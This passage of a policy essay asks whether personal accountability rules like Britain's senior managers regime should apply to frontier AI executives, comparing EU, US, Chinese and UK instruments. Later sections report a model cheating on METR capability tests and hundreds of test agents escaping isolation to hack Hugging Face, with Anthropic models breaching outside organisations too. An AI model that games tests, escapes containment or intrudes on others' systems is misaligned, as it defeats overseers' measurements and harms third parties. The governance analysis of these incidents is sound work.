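- has a legitimate reason to ask.

The third condition matters even though customers care about results. Somebody who will be judged on a result cannot change a decision she has already made, and her easiest defence is to insist that it will come right in the end. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw showed this in 1992 with business students who had backed one of two beers and then learned that it was selling badly. When the students divided up a further marketing budget, those who expected to be judged on how they decided put less into the failing beer than those who expected to be judged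 on the outcome.

The British regime meets some of these conditions. Under the "reasonable steps" standard, regulators assess how a manager made a decision, and the FCA's guidance rules out hindsight. Managers also sign their Statements of Responsibilities before they make most of the decisions they will have to explain. But regulators usually start asking questions after a bad result, and managers may reasonably suspect that the result affects how regulators view their process. Accountability also does less good once a manager has inherited a running system or told the board that a system is ready.

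Some of Hickman and Brener's interviewees complained that the FCA was understaffed, lacked expertise and lost people quickly. A manager who expects the regulator to be poorly informed has less reason to think hard and more reason to produce a lot of paperwork. The FCA's examples of good practice also show managers what it would like to see. They should raise standards at the worst firms, but could encourage the others to copy the examples and do no more.

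### From the laboratory to the boardroom

The students made their own decisions and expected to explain them within the hour to somebody with no power over their careers. An executive oversees other people's decisions, may have to explain them five years later with a lawyer present, and could lose her livelihood. The higher stakes might make her more careful than the students or more defensive, and these experiments do not show which. She also has more time than the students had, and staff who can stay vigilant for her.

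The biggest difference is that the correct information in the flying task was always on the screen, so a student who felt accountable only had to look at it. The figure that would alert the chief operating officer may not be in any of her reports, however accountable she feels.

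## Who answers for frontier AI systems now

Suppose the bank replaces its fraud system with a general-purpose model rented from a frontier AI developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable models. The chief operating officer still answers to British regulators for the blocked cards, but somebody at the developer decided how to train the model, what to test and when to release it. The laws and codes written for such developers since 2025 give them duties, but differ on whether a developer must identify who is responsible within the company. Nearly all penalise only the company.

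### Europe's code and its four jobs

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that could cause harm on a very large scale, which it calls systemic risk. A provider can show that it complies by following a voluntary code, drafted by independent experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a commitment on allocating responsibility, which divides the management of systemic risk into four jobs:

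- **Oversight** goes to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** goes to the executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as research and product development. They can assign parts of it to managers below them.
- **Support and monitoring** goes to at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run that work.
- **Assurance** goes to somebody such as the head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the other arrangements are adequate.

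A company that divides the jobs this way is presumed to have met the measure, though it may choose another arrangement. It must also give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power. It describes the allocation in a safety framework that it sends to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

This is close to a British bank's responsibilities map. It also partly meets the tracing condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, because the executive who owns the risk runs the research and should be able to understand what the model can do. But the AI Office doesn't vet these executives and can't fine them. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding access to a model or recalling it,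 began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### The signature California nearly required

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the most expensive AI models. It would have required each developer to designate senior staff to be responsible for compliance, and to send the state's attorney general a yearly statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior.

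The statement had to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials the officer had reviewed, the tests that supported the statement and the outsiders the company had relied on. Carlos Abarca's attestation at TSB included no such description of his checks.

An earlier draft exposed anyone who signed a false certificate to prosecution for perjury, but legislators removed the criminal penalties in August 2024. The remaining civil penalties were aimed mainly at the developer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering how risky their uses were, so the veto is little evidence for or against requiring an officer's signature.

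### What three American states enacted

California tried again a year later with SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. The main duties in all three apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage.

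SB 53 does not require a developer to name anyone responsible for safety. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the Act, a developer's framework must cover the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries it out. A company could comply by naming an executive or by describing a committee. Only the attorney general can sue, and the company pays the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered, a far smaller share than Abarca paid out of his income.

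A developer that fails to comply with its own framework commits a violation, so a company that promised that a named officer would approve every release could be penalised for releasing a model without that approval. The company could also remove that commitment by amending the framework, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 has stricter requirements for what senior people must be told. Large developers must let staff who work on safety incidents report serious dangers anonymously, and must share these reports at least once a quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. An executive who received such a report would find it hard to claim later that she hadn't been told. But AGORA's text of the law sets no penalty for an officer who reads the report and does nothing.

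New York has moved away from requiring AI developers to name the people responsible for compliance. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 required a safety protocol that would "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance" (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). It also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

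Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original text with one that follows California's law almost word for word in places. It removed the reference to senior personnel, the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the larger penalties. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

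The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) will require a privately held developer to tell the state who owns 5% or more of it, and every large developer to name a first, second and third point of contact. The first contact's duty is to receive the government's questions, which a junior lawyer could do.

The law sets up an office inside New York's Department of Financial Services and lets it consider additional reporting requirements. The department already requires the financial firms it regulates to file a yearly cybersecurity statement signed by the firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer. It therefore has some experience of having executives who may not understand a technical subject sign alongside a specialist who does.

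From 2028, Illinois will make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, a requirement that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a first. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor's report must assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying them out. SB 1047's audit clause had almost the same wording, but that bill also directly required developers to designate those people. The Illinois law omits that requirement, so it pushes companies to put somebody in charge mainly by having an auditor check whether they have.

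The word "empowerment" is still useful, because an auditor could report that the head of safety has an impressive title but cannot delay a release. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, which might embarrass it into giving that person more authority. The lead auditor, who must have no financial interest in the developer, has to sign the report and certify the results, but no executive of the developer has to sign anything comparable. The penalties match New York's and again fall on the company.

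### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

Six named people signed the accord, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court against them or their companies. The reported measures give the work to a committee and an auditor, whose roles resemble the EU's oversight and assurance roles, but they include no executive who owns the risk.

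### The posts that companies created themselves

Some developers had created safety roles before any law addressed them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest to a senior manager in the British sense, because one identifiable person holds the post. Under the October 2024 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model was safe enough to train further or release. The officer also received staff reports of policy breaches, and had to tell the board promptly about breaches that created a serious risk.

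Anthropic gave the job that month to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He clearly understood the technology, but as the leader of the company's science he fits the EU code's ownership job much better than its monitoring job, which the code reserves for an executive who does not run research. The officer's authority also comes from a policy that the company can change, and Anthropic rewrote all of it in February 2026.

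OpenAI relies more on committees. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group of staff from different teams reviews the evidence on a model's risks and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject them. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can reverse them.

The board committee has unusual backing. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise its non-profit parent, that the committee would remain part of the non-profit and could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, would sit on the non-profit's board but not on the board of the business, which makes him less dependent on the people whose releases he may stop. These arrangements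 set no penalty for him or the other members if the committee approves a model it should have stopped.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. It lets the appropriate corporate governance body decide whether the safety case for a release is adequate, but does not identify a person.

### The name on China's form

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people to register their algorithms with the internet regulator. Rules from 2023 extend this requirement to generative AI services that could do the same. The 2022 rules make the company responsible for the security of its algorithms and require it to employ suitable specialists, but they do not mention a named officer. That requirement appears in the user manual for the online filing system, which instructs companies to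 enter the name and contact details of an "algorithm security responsible person".

China therefore does ask for a named individual, although through an administrative form. The provider pays the fine for breaking the 2022 rules, which is at most 100,000 yuan. But other Chinese laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, let regulators fine the managers directly responsible for a breach, and the person named on the form would be an obvious person to investigate first.

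### Two British laws that come close

Britain has no statute for frontier AI developers, but technology executives can go to prison under its Online Safety Act 2023. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can order an online service to provide information and to name a senior manager who is in a position to ensure compliance. If the company then commits an offence, such as ignoring the order or giving false answers, a named manager who failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it is also guilty. The maximum sentence is two years in the more serious cases.

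That manager answers for the information, not for the safety of the service. She doesn't need to know how a model works to make sure her company sends Ofcom the test results it asked for, though she may need an engineer to tell her whether the results are complete.

A company commits a separate offence if it disobeys a formal Ofcom decision ordering it to fix a breach of certain child safety duties. Officers who consented to the offence, connived at it or allowed it through neglect can also be prosecuted. By then Ofcom has told the company what it must do, so an executive would struggle to argue that she did not understand the problem.

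Ofcom's codes under the Act borrow more directly from finance. They recommend that every service name a person accountable to its most senior governing body for its duties on illegal content. Large services, and those with several kinds of risk, should also write statements of responsibilities for the senior staff who manage those risks. But if a service breaches its duties, Ofcom fines the company.

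The Act was written for search engines and services where users share content, so it covers only some chatbots. The government has announced that it will bring AI chatbots within scope, which the FCA welcomed in its April 2026 reply to MPs, according to Regulation Tomorrow. The Act would still have little to do with a model that a bank rents to screen card payments.

The critical third parties regime is much more relevant to the chief operating officer's problem. Since January 2025, the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA have been able to supervise a technology supplier directly, but only if the Treasury has designated it as one whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated supplier must manage the risks to its services, test its resilience and report serious incidents. It must also appoint someone with suitable knowledge and authority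 as the regulators' central point of contact.

If a supplier breaks these rules, the regulators can censure it publicly or restrict the services it sells to financial firms, but they have no equivalent of the duty of responsibility to enforce against its executives. The bank's senior managers remain accountable for their side of the relationship. Designation would therefore mean that the bank's supplier is better supervised, but it would not remove anything from the chief operating officer's Statement of Responsibilities.

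In its January 2026 report, the Treasury Committee asked the government to designate the major AI and cloud companies by the end of the year. As Regulation Tomorrow reports, the Treasury replied in April that it was still gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions in 2026. At that point it had not designated any AI provider. Even if the Treasury chose a large cloud company that also trains AI models, the regime would cover only the services the company supplies to finance, not its decision to release a new model to the public.

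### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Does it require a named person? | What that person does | Who bears the sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Assigns jobs to executives and a board committee | Own, monitor, oversee or check systemic risk | Company, under the AI Act |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, a signing officer and senior staff | Sign a yearly statement and explain the checks behind it | Mainly the company |
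| California SB 53 | No | Officers and directors receive staff safety reports | Company |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Contacts only | Receive the government's questions | Company |
| Illinois SB 315 | Contacts; auditor checks for senior personnel | Carry out the company's controls | Company |
| White House accord | No, on the reported terms | A board committee oversees | Nobody |
| China's algorithm filing | Yes, on the filing form | Take responsibility for algorithm security | Company; managers under other laws |
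| Anthropic's policy (2024 version) | Yes | Decide on releases with the chief executive | None in law |
| OpenAI's arrangements (2025) | A board committee with a named chair | Review releases and halt them if necessary | None in law |
| UK Online Safety Act | Yes, if Ofcom demands it | Make sure Ofcom gets truthful information | Company and the named manager |
| UK critical third parties regime | A central point of contact | Deal with the regulators | Company |

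*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should be made to adopt and publish safety frameworks. The table fits that description. Legislators have mostly asked companies to describe how they manage the risk and then to do what they described, which leaves each company free to decide whether to put any one person in charge.

The instruments that require a named person usually require only a contact for correspondence. The main exception is the Online Safety Act, which punishes managers for withholding information or for letting the company defy an order. An executive can avoid both offences without understanding the technology. No law in the table makes an executive personally liable for failing to take reasonable steps to control a frontier model's risks.

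Several elements of senior-manager accountability already exist for frontier AI, but in different places. The EU code assigns responsibilities within the company, SB 1047 would have required a signed statement with reasons, and OpenAI's board committee can stop a release. A chief operating officer at a British bank has a version of all these duties and powers, and can also be fined. If a defect in the AI model her bank rents blocked thousands of customers' cards, regulators could investigate her personally for relying on it, but they would have no comparable power over the executive who released it.

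## Whether a senior managers regime would suit frontier AI developers

In his London speech of 12 July 2023, *Our emerging regulatory approach to Big Tech and Artificial Intelligence*, FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi mentioned recent suggestions in Parliament for a "bespoke SMCR-type regime" to make the most senior people running AI systems personally accountable (Rathi, 2023). He said these people might never have held a job that a regulator scrutinised, but would become increasingly central to firms' decisions and the safety of markets. He expected the idea to be important in future debate, but did not endorse it or say who had suggested it.

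Rathi also asked whether accountability should sit with users, firms or AI developers, but did not answer. He did not say either whether someone making a good cup of tea needs to know why the water molecules speed up, or only that the tea is good.

He may have been thinking of Lord Holmes of Richmond, who had raised something similar in the House of Lords a month earlier. Hansard's *Report (3rd Day) (Continued)* (2023) records his amendment, which would have made financial firms that use AI designate an officer responsible for "ensuring" its use was safe, ethical, unbiased and non-discriminatory. Read literally, this is harsher than the senior managers regime, because a competent person can take reasonable steps but nobody can ensure that a model is unbiased. Holmes also asked ministers to consider an AI officer on the board of every company. According to Hansard's *Financial Services and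 Markets Bill*, Lord Harlech replied for the government that the amendments could cause "unintended complications", and Holmes withdrew them.

The idea returned in July 2026 as Amendment 168 to the current Financial Services and Markets Bill. Westminster Brief's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* quotes the amendment's sponsor as wanting a "point person" for AI in every financial institution, though in a small firm this could be a function rather than a separate job. Neither version would have applied to a company like OpenAI, which trains models but is not a financial institution.

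### Supporters without a scheme

No one seems to have developed Rathi's remark into a detailed scheme for frontier AI developers. Such a scheme would specify which jobs it covers, who approves the people in them, and what "reasonable steps" means for someone about to train a model. The proposals from 2025 and 2026 contain at most parts of this.

Giorgos Tsetis (2026), who co-founded the hair supplement company Nutrafol and has invested in Anthropic and xAI, has made the proposal closest in spirit to the British regime. He argued in Fortune in October that AI executives should face personal consequences when they release systems they know to be seriously risky, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems. He would not punish them for every failure, and he leaves open whether the liability should be civil or criminal. His list mostly covers executives who know about a danger, while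 the British duty also applies to those who should have known.

US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced an AI Agent Accountability Act in October 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, what their agents could do and failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place. Murphy said the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly "or face prison time". But the provisions MeriTalk describes apply to developers and operators, and it is not clear how a prosecutor would hold a chief executive liable for a company's missing safeguard.

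Others want the threat of prosecution without a new regulator. Common Dreams' *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk, We Should Nail Them* argues that state prosecutors could use existing law, partly because its author does not trust the present federal government to oversee AI. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) compares AI companies with the companies whose accounting failures led to the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and complains that nobody is personally liable for misrepresenting a model's safety.

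Opponents are harder to name because nobody has presented them with a scheme. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation in general. The heads of the AI companies have mostly backed plans that would vet models but not the executives who release them.

### The case for named duties

A small number of people make the most important decisions. Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimates that five to ten American companies produce frontier systems. If each had four designated posts, a regulator would need to approve 20 to 40 people. The PRA already covers thousands of posts at banks and insurers.

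Those people would also be easier, in some ways, to hold to account than the chief operating officer who rents a model. She lacks expertise, and her vendor may withhold information. An executive who runs research at a developer usually has the expertise and can order any test the company can run. The model is still opaque to the research executive, but she can't blame anyone else for withholding the results.

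Assigned duties would also establish who must stop a release. Suppose a test team reports on Thursday that a model helps with something dangerous more often than expected, and the company has told customers it will launch on Monday. If five executives each think that another will raise the problem, the model may be released because nobody objected. A Statement of Responsibilities would make one of them responsible for the decision.

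Tsetis adds that personal exposure makes a manager worry about what her checklist of tests leaves out. He is drawing on his experience of running a supplement company, and the evidence that accountability changes executives' behaviour is limited. But accountability may suit AI companies better than banks, because AI executives can act on their worries directly.

### Whether anyone knows what "reasonable" means

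A regulator can judge a banker against what other competent bankers do. This comparison is harder for frontier AI executives, because only a few dozen people have ever decided whether to release a frontier model, most of them work for competing companies, and they disagree about when a model is too dangerous. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that developers assured MPs they would not release unsafe models, but that the companies use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

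The measurements are also unsettled. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a framework for federal law that OpenAI published in June. It found that the framework specified preemption, the rule that federal law overrides state law, far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessor bodies on which the rest depended. The institute concluded that most of what would make the system work "has yet to be built".

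This objection is serious when an executive has made a close decision about a capable model. It is much weaker if she launched before the tests had finished, broke the company's published policy or told staff to leave a warning out of a report. A tribunal could judge that conduct without deciding how dangerous the model was. Carlos Abarca's failure to ask for an updated letter similarly had little to do with banking technology.

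A company that promised very little would then have little to answer for. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, proposes holding every covered developer's safety framework to minimum federal standards, which would give a tribunal a starting point. An executive who met those standards, heard a real disagreement among her specialists and chose the less cautious course for stated reasons should probably win her case, since John Pottage won his with a weaker one.

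### Who would approve and supervise them

The British regime depends on a regulator that can refuse a candidate and keep questioning those it approves for years afterwards. Britain's expertise in frontier AI is concentrated in one body, and no body has comparable powers over developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published by MPs on 18 November 2026, calls the government's AI Security Institute an internationally recognised centre for testing AI, but stresses that it is not a regulator and relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* similarly complains that British regulators cannot test a system before release or prevent its release.

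The MPs want a separate regulator that could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and testing, and block a release. In the Society for Computers & Law's summary, these recommendations put the duties on developers and do not mention named executives. But a regulator with such powers could also approve a few dozen senior managers without much trouble.

American proposals differ over who should oversee AI developers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that companies fund a standards body supervised by the government and modelled on FINRA, which polices American brokers. Companies would at first volunteer models for review up to 30 days before release, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI supported the plan. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency with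 the legal power to block unsafe models, like the agency that certifies aircraft. According to a contributor to Lawfare, Bloomberg reported days after Hassabis published his plan that the Treasury Secretary had helped develop a proposal for a regulator modelled on FINRA and that the White House was reviewing it.

FINRA would also be a useful model because it registers individual brokers and their supervisors as well as firms, and can bar those individuals from the industry. An AI body that copied this could approve executives as well as models, though supporters of these plans have not emphasised this advantage.

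Government approval of models could weaken personal accountability, however. ARI reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on criteria it has not specified. If something went wrong with a model that had passed such a review, the executive responsible would point to the approval. That would be a fair defence for anything the reviewers had examined, but not for a test result she had not shown them.

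### Founders and foreigners

In many AI companies a founder can overrule everybody else. If the law made the head of safety responsible for releases but the founder could dismiss her for blocking one, she would take the blame for decisions she didn't control, a position Elish calls the moral crumple zone, and the public would be no safer. The remedy is to give the duty to the person who makes the decision. That is often the chief executive, who should have to record any decision to overrule the head of safety and answer for it personally. The regime would also need to cover a founder who has no executive job but enough votes to replace the board, since he could otherwise give instructions and leave somebody else accountable.

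Geography is a bigger problem for Britain. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that companies headquartered in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Foreign banks with British branches already have to name a senior manager for the branch. An AI company could do the same, but the head of its London office does not decide what happens in a training run in Texas. Naming that person would only give the regulator someone to contact and, after a disaster, someone to blame for decisions made elsewhere.

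Britain could instead refuse access to its market unless the company accepted duties for the executives who make the decisions. This threat would be strong coming from the United States or the EU, but weaker from Britain alone. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, need not have an office or a paying customer in Britain. An American regime would reach most of the relevant people directly. None of this helps with developers in China, a gap that TechCentral also finds in Hassabis's plan.

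### The danger of encouraging silence

An executive who could lose her career over an incident has a reason not to look for one. She might tell staff to discuss problems by telephone rather than in writing, let lawyers run every inquiry, or avoid commissioning tests whose results would oblige her to act. The public now needs AI companies to look for incidents and disclose them, because an incident at one company is often the best warning available to the others.

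Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that current secrecy about tests and safety measures makes it hard to verify developers' claims or to assign liability fairly. They propose systematic safety documentation, drawing on the rules for nuclear power, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. On this view, records protect a careful executive, because without them she can't show that she took a warning seriously and may look like somebody who ignored it.

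A duty on executives to report problems works only if the law treats concealment as worse than failure. A regulator could promise that prompt and complete reporting would count heavily in an executive's favour, and reserve its most severe penalties for hiding or destroying evidence. Staff also need a way to raise concerns without going through the executive. Former employees told the MPs' inquiry that commercial pressures and contractual restrictions discourage people from speaking up, and a duty on the executive does little to remove these obstacles.

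Even with these protections, lawyers will advise some executives to write less down. The size of the effect is unknown, and for frontier AI it could be large enough to make the regime harmful.

### Making the company pay instead

Many reformers would make the company liable rather than its executives. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a model bill for American states. Under the bill, a frontier developer would pay for any catastrophic harm its model caused, even if it had not been careless, and could not defend itself by arguing that the model had "acted on its own". If several developers had contributed to the model, the victims could recover everything from any one of them. That company could then claim a share from the others according to how far each had caused the harm.

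Strict liability has an advantage here because a court need not decide what a reasonable developer would have done when nobody agrees. The company has to work that out itself, and it knows more than a regulator does. If it buys insurance, the insurer will want to inspect its precautions before offering a price.

An AI developer that is liable for harm pays only after the harm occurs, and only up to what it owns. If it is worth $100 billion and causes $500 billion of damage, four-fifths of the loss falls on others, so it has too little reason to prevent the accident. Insurers also have almost no past claims from which to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. An executive's personal wealth would not cover the damage either, but under a senior managers regime a regulator could ban or fine her for reckless testing even if it hurt nobody.

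European politicians face the same choice. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left when the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. The debate she describes covers harm done during testing, before a company has sold anything.

Criminal law is another way to hold the company responsible. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would treat what an AI does as the conduct of the firm that controls it and benefits from it, as if the AI were an employee. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI companies criminally liable for preventable harm* argues for a purpose-built offence instead. In Britain, firms can now be guilty of crimes that their senior managers commit under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, according to New Law Journal.

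These alternatives can be combined with named duties. Strict liability gives the board a reason to care about safety, and a Statement of Responsibilities shows the board which executive to ask. If legislators would accept only one, strict liability would do more for victims, though named duties would do more to address near misses.

### What an executive could rely on

Suppose an executive at a developer must decide how tightly to secure a new model, and her specialists cannot agree on how capable it is. This happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, a non-profit that measures AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's estimates for the model, published in June 2026, ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated.

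Scoring a cheated run as a failure gives the lower figure, a day and a half of work. Scoring it as a success gives the higher one, nearly seven weeks, which is about 24 times as long. METR did not consider the figures robust. If the company's policy required tighter security for models above 100 hours, the scoring choice would determine whether this model needed it.

An executive can't settle that by asking a better expert, because METR's staff are already among the best, but she can ask what each estimate is for. The lower figure is a fairer guide to a model's commercial value, because a model that succeeds by cheating may be no use to a customer who wants software built honestly. The higher figure is the safer assumption for security, because a model that gets results by breaking the rules of a test may break other rules. The cheating is also itself a finding, and reporting a single number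 would hide it.

She could therefore reasonably choose precautions that would be adequate if the more worried specialists were right, at least where these are cheap or the decision is hard to reverse. She can restart a paused training run next week, but she can't recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. If she rejected a precaution because it was very expensive, she would have to explain why she accepted the risk, and someone who did not report to her should read the explanation.

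In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that safety cases should precede training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough in particular conditions. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and oil rigs. Writing one before training is harder, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The evidence has to come from earlier models, from forecasts of what more training will add, and from tests of the building and computers that the run will use.

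An early safety case would therefore be a weak prediction of what the model will be able to do, but it could be quite a good plan. It might commit the company to measuring the model at set intervals, specify the results that would stop the run, and describe the containment in enough detail for somebody else to attack it. An executive could rely on such a plan because she can check whether the measurements took place and whether the stop worked.

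An executive should be more careful about outside certificates. Several American states have considered letting private organisations verify AI developers' safety, and Connecticut has created a pilot under which it may approve up to five. Certification there will help a developer in court but won't protect it completely. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under such plans the developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers. An executive who picked the most agreeable of the five would have something like the letter Abarca received from SABIS. The certificate would be worth more if the regulator had chosen the certifier.

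### An allocation of four duties

The allocation below is an illustration, and no legislator or company has proposed it. It combines the British idea of a named person responsible for each area with the EU code's separation between those who run research and those who check it.

| Duty | Possible holder | What she answers for | What she can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Head of research | A reviewed safety case before each large run, and the checks during it | Stop the run |
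| Evaluation security | Head of security, outside the research division | Whether a test environment can contain the model being tested | Stop or refuse a test |
| Release | Chief executive | Who gets the model, on what evidence and with what limits | Delay or withdraw the model |
| Incident reporting | Chief risk officer | Finding out quickly what happened, and telling regulators and victims | Report without permission |

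Each holder can act alone to stop work, but restarting it should need the agreement of a second holder or a board committee. Restarting a test by mistake could be much worse than wasting some money by stopping one by mistake.

The head of research should not be responsible for evaluation security, because she wants the results and the tests delay her work. The chief executive should hold the release duty, because she could overrule anyone else who held it. The duty to report failures should go to someone who was not responsible for them.

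All four would delegate most of the work, and the stepwise test for delegation would apply to them as it does to a banker. The head of security would not examine every connection between the test computers and the internet herself, but she should know who did, when, and whether that person tried to reach the internet from the test computers.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, some of the AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. METR's independent investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined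 the attack.

OpenAI had not released anything, so a regime that applied only to releases would have missed the incident. For much the same reason, the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want safeguards to apply during development. Under the allocation above, the head of security would have been accountable for the evaluation and the chief risk officer for the response. The head of research would have been accountable only if she had pressed for the test to go ahead against advice, and the chief executive only if she had overruled someone or left the head of security without the staff to do the job.

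The head of security could have known a good deal beforehand. A company that tests whether agents can hack must allow for the possibility that they can. She could also have known from METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, published the month before, that one of the company's models cheated in tests often enough to make the results hard to interpret. That finding concerned scoring, not containment, but it was a reason to doubt that a model would stay within the rules of an exercise.

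She probably could not have known that hundreds of agents would take part, since few people would have predicted it. She probably could not have known about the breaches by Anthropic's models either. They had breached three organisations in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, but the company disclosed this only on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency. OpenAI might have learned of these breaches in time if Anthropic had noticed them by then and had a duty to report them promptly.

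She could have seen that the isolation mattered without predicting the number of agents. Reasonable steps before the test would have included having somebody independent try to break out of the environment, setting an alarm for any unexpected outside connection, starting with a few agents before running many, and making sure someone with the power to stop the test was on duty on 11 July, a Saturday.

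Whether she would have been liable depends on what she and her staff did, and the same incident could lead to very different results:

- If nobody had tested the isolation, she would have little defence, because the need for a test was obvious.
- If a competent team had tested it and missed an obscure weakness, she should probably escape a penalty, as long as the alarms and the off switch were adequate too.
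- If her staff had warned her about the weakness and she had let the test begin anyway, she would need a very good reason.

The chief risk officer's position depends on the week between the end of the attack and OpenAI's discovery. Before 16 July she would have relied on alarms and, if there were any, would have to explain why they did not alert her. After Hugging Face's disclosure, checking its own records was an easy and obvious step for any company that had been running hacking tests that weekend. OpenAI reached its answer four days later. That may be quick if staff started at once and had a vast number of records to search, or slow if they started on 19 July.

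OpenAI later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as it announced on 18 August. The company clearly had the power to stop its own work. Assigning duties to named managers would have settled in advance who was supposed to use that power in July.

### What would settle the dispute

The objection about standards is the easiest to test. Researchers could collect plans for risky evaluations from several developers, remove the names, and ask experienced evaluators at other organisations to list the precautions they would insist on. The July plan could be included if the evaluators did not know what followed. If most evaluators asked for the same few things, "reasonable steps" would already have a usable meaning for evaluation security, even if nobody agreed about when to release a model. If their lists barely overlapped, it would be unfair to penalise an executive for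 choosing the wrong one.

A regulator could use unannounced drills to test whether assigning duties to named executives helps. It would give a junior employee a realistic warning at an inconvenient hour and measure how long the company took to stop the affected test. If companies with a named executive stopped in twenty minutes and the others spent a day finding out who could decide, that would be good evidence for the regime. The regulator should also track what happens to executives who use their power to stop work, because if the first to do so loses her job, others probably won't use it.

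Disclosure is harder to measure, since a company that reports fewer incidents may have become safer or more secretive. Independent auditors would have to search a random sample of each company's records for incidents and check what share the company had reported. If that share fell after executives became personally liable, the regime would be suppressing information that everyone else needs, and legislators should prefer to hold the company financially liable instead.
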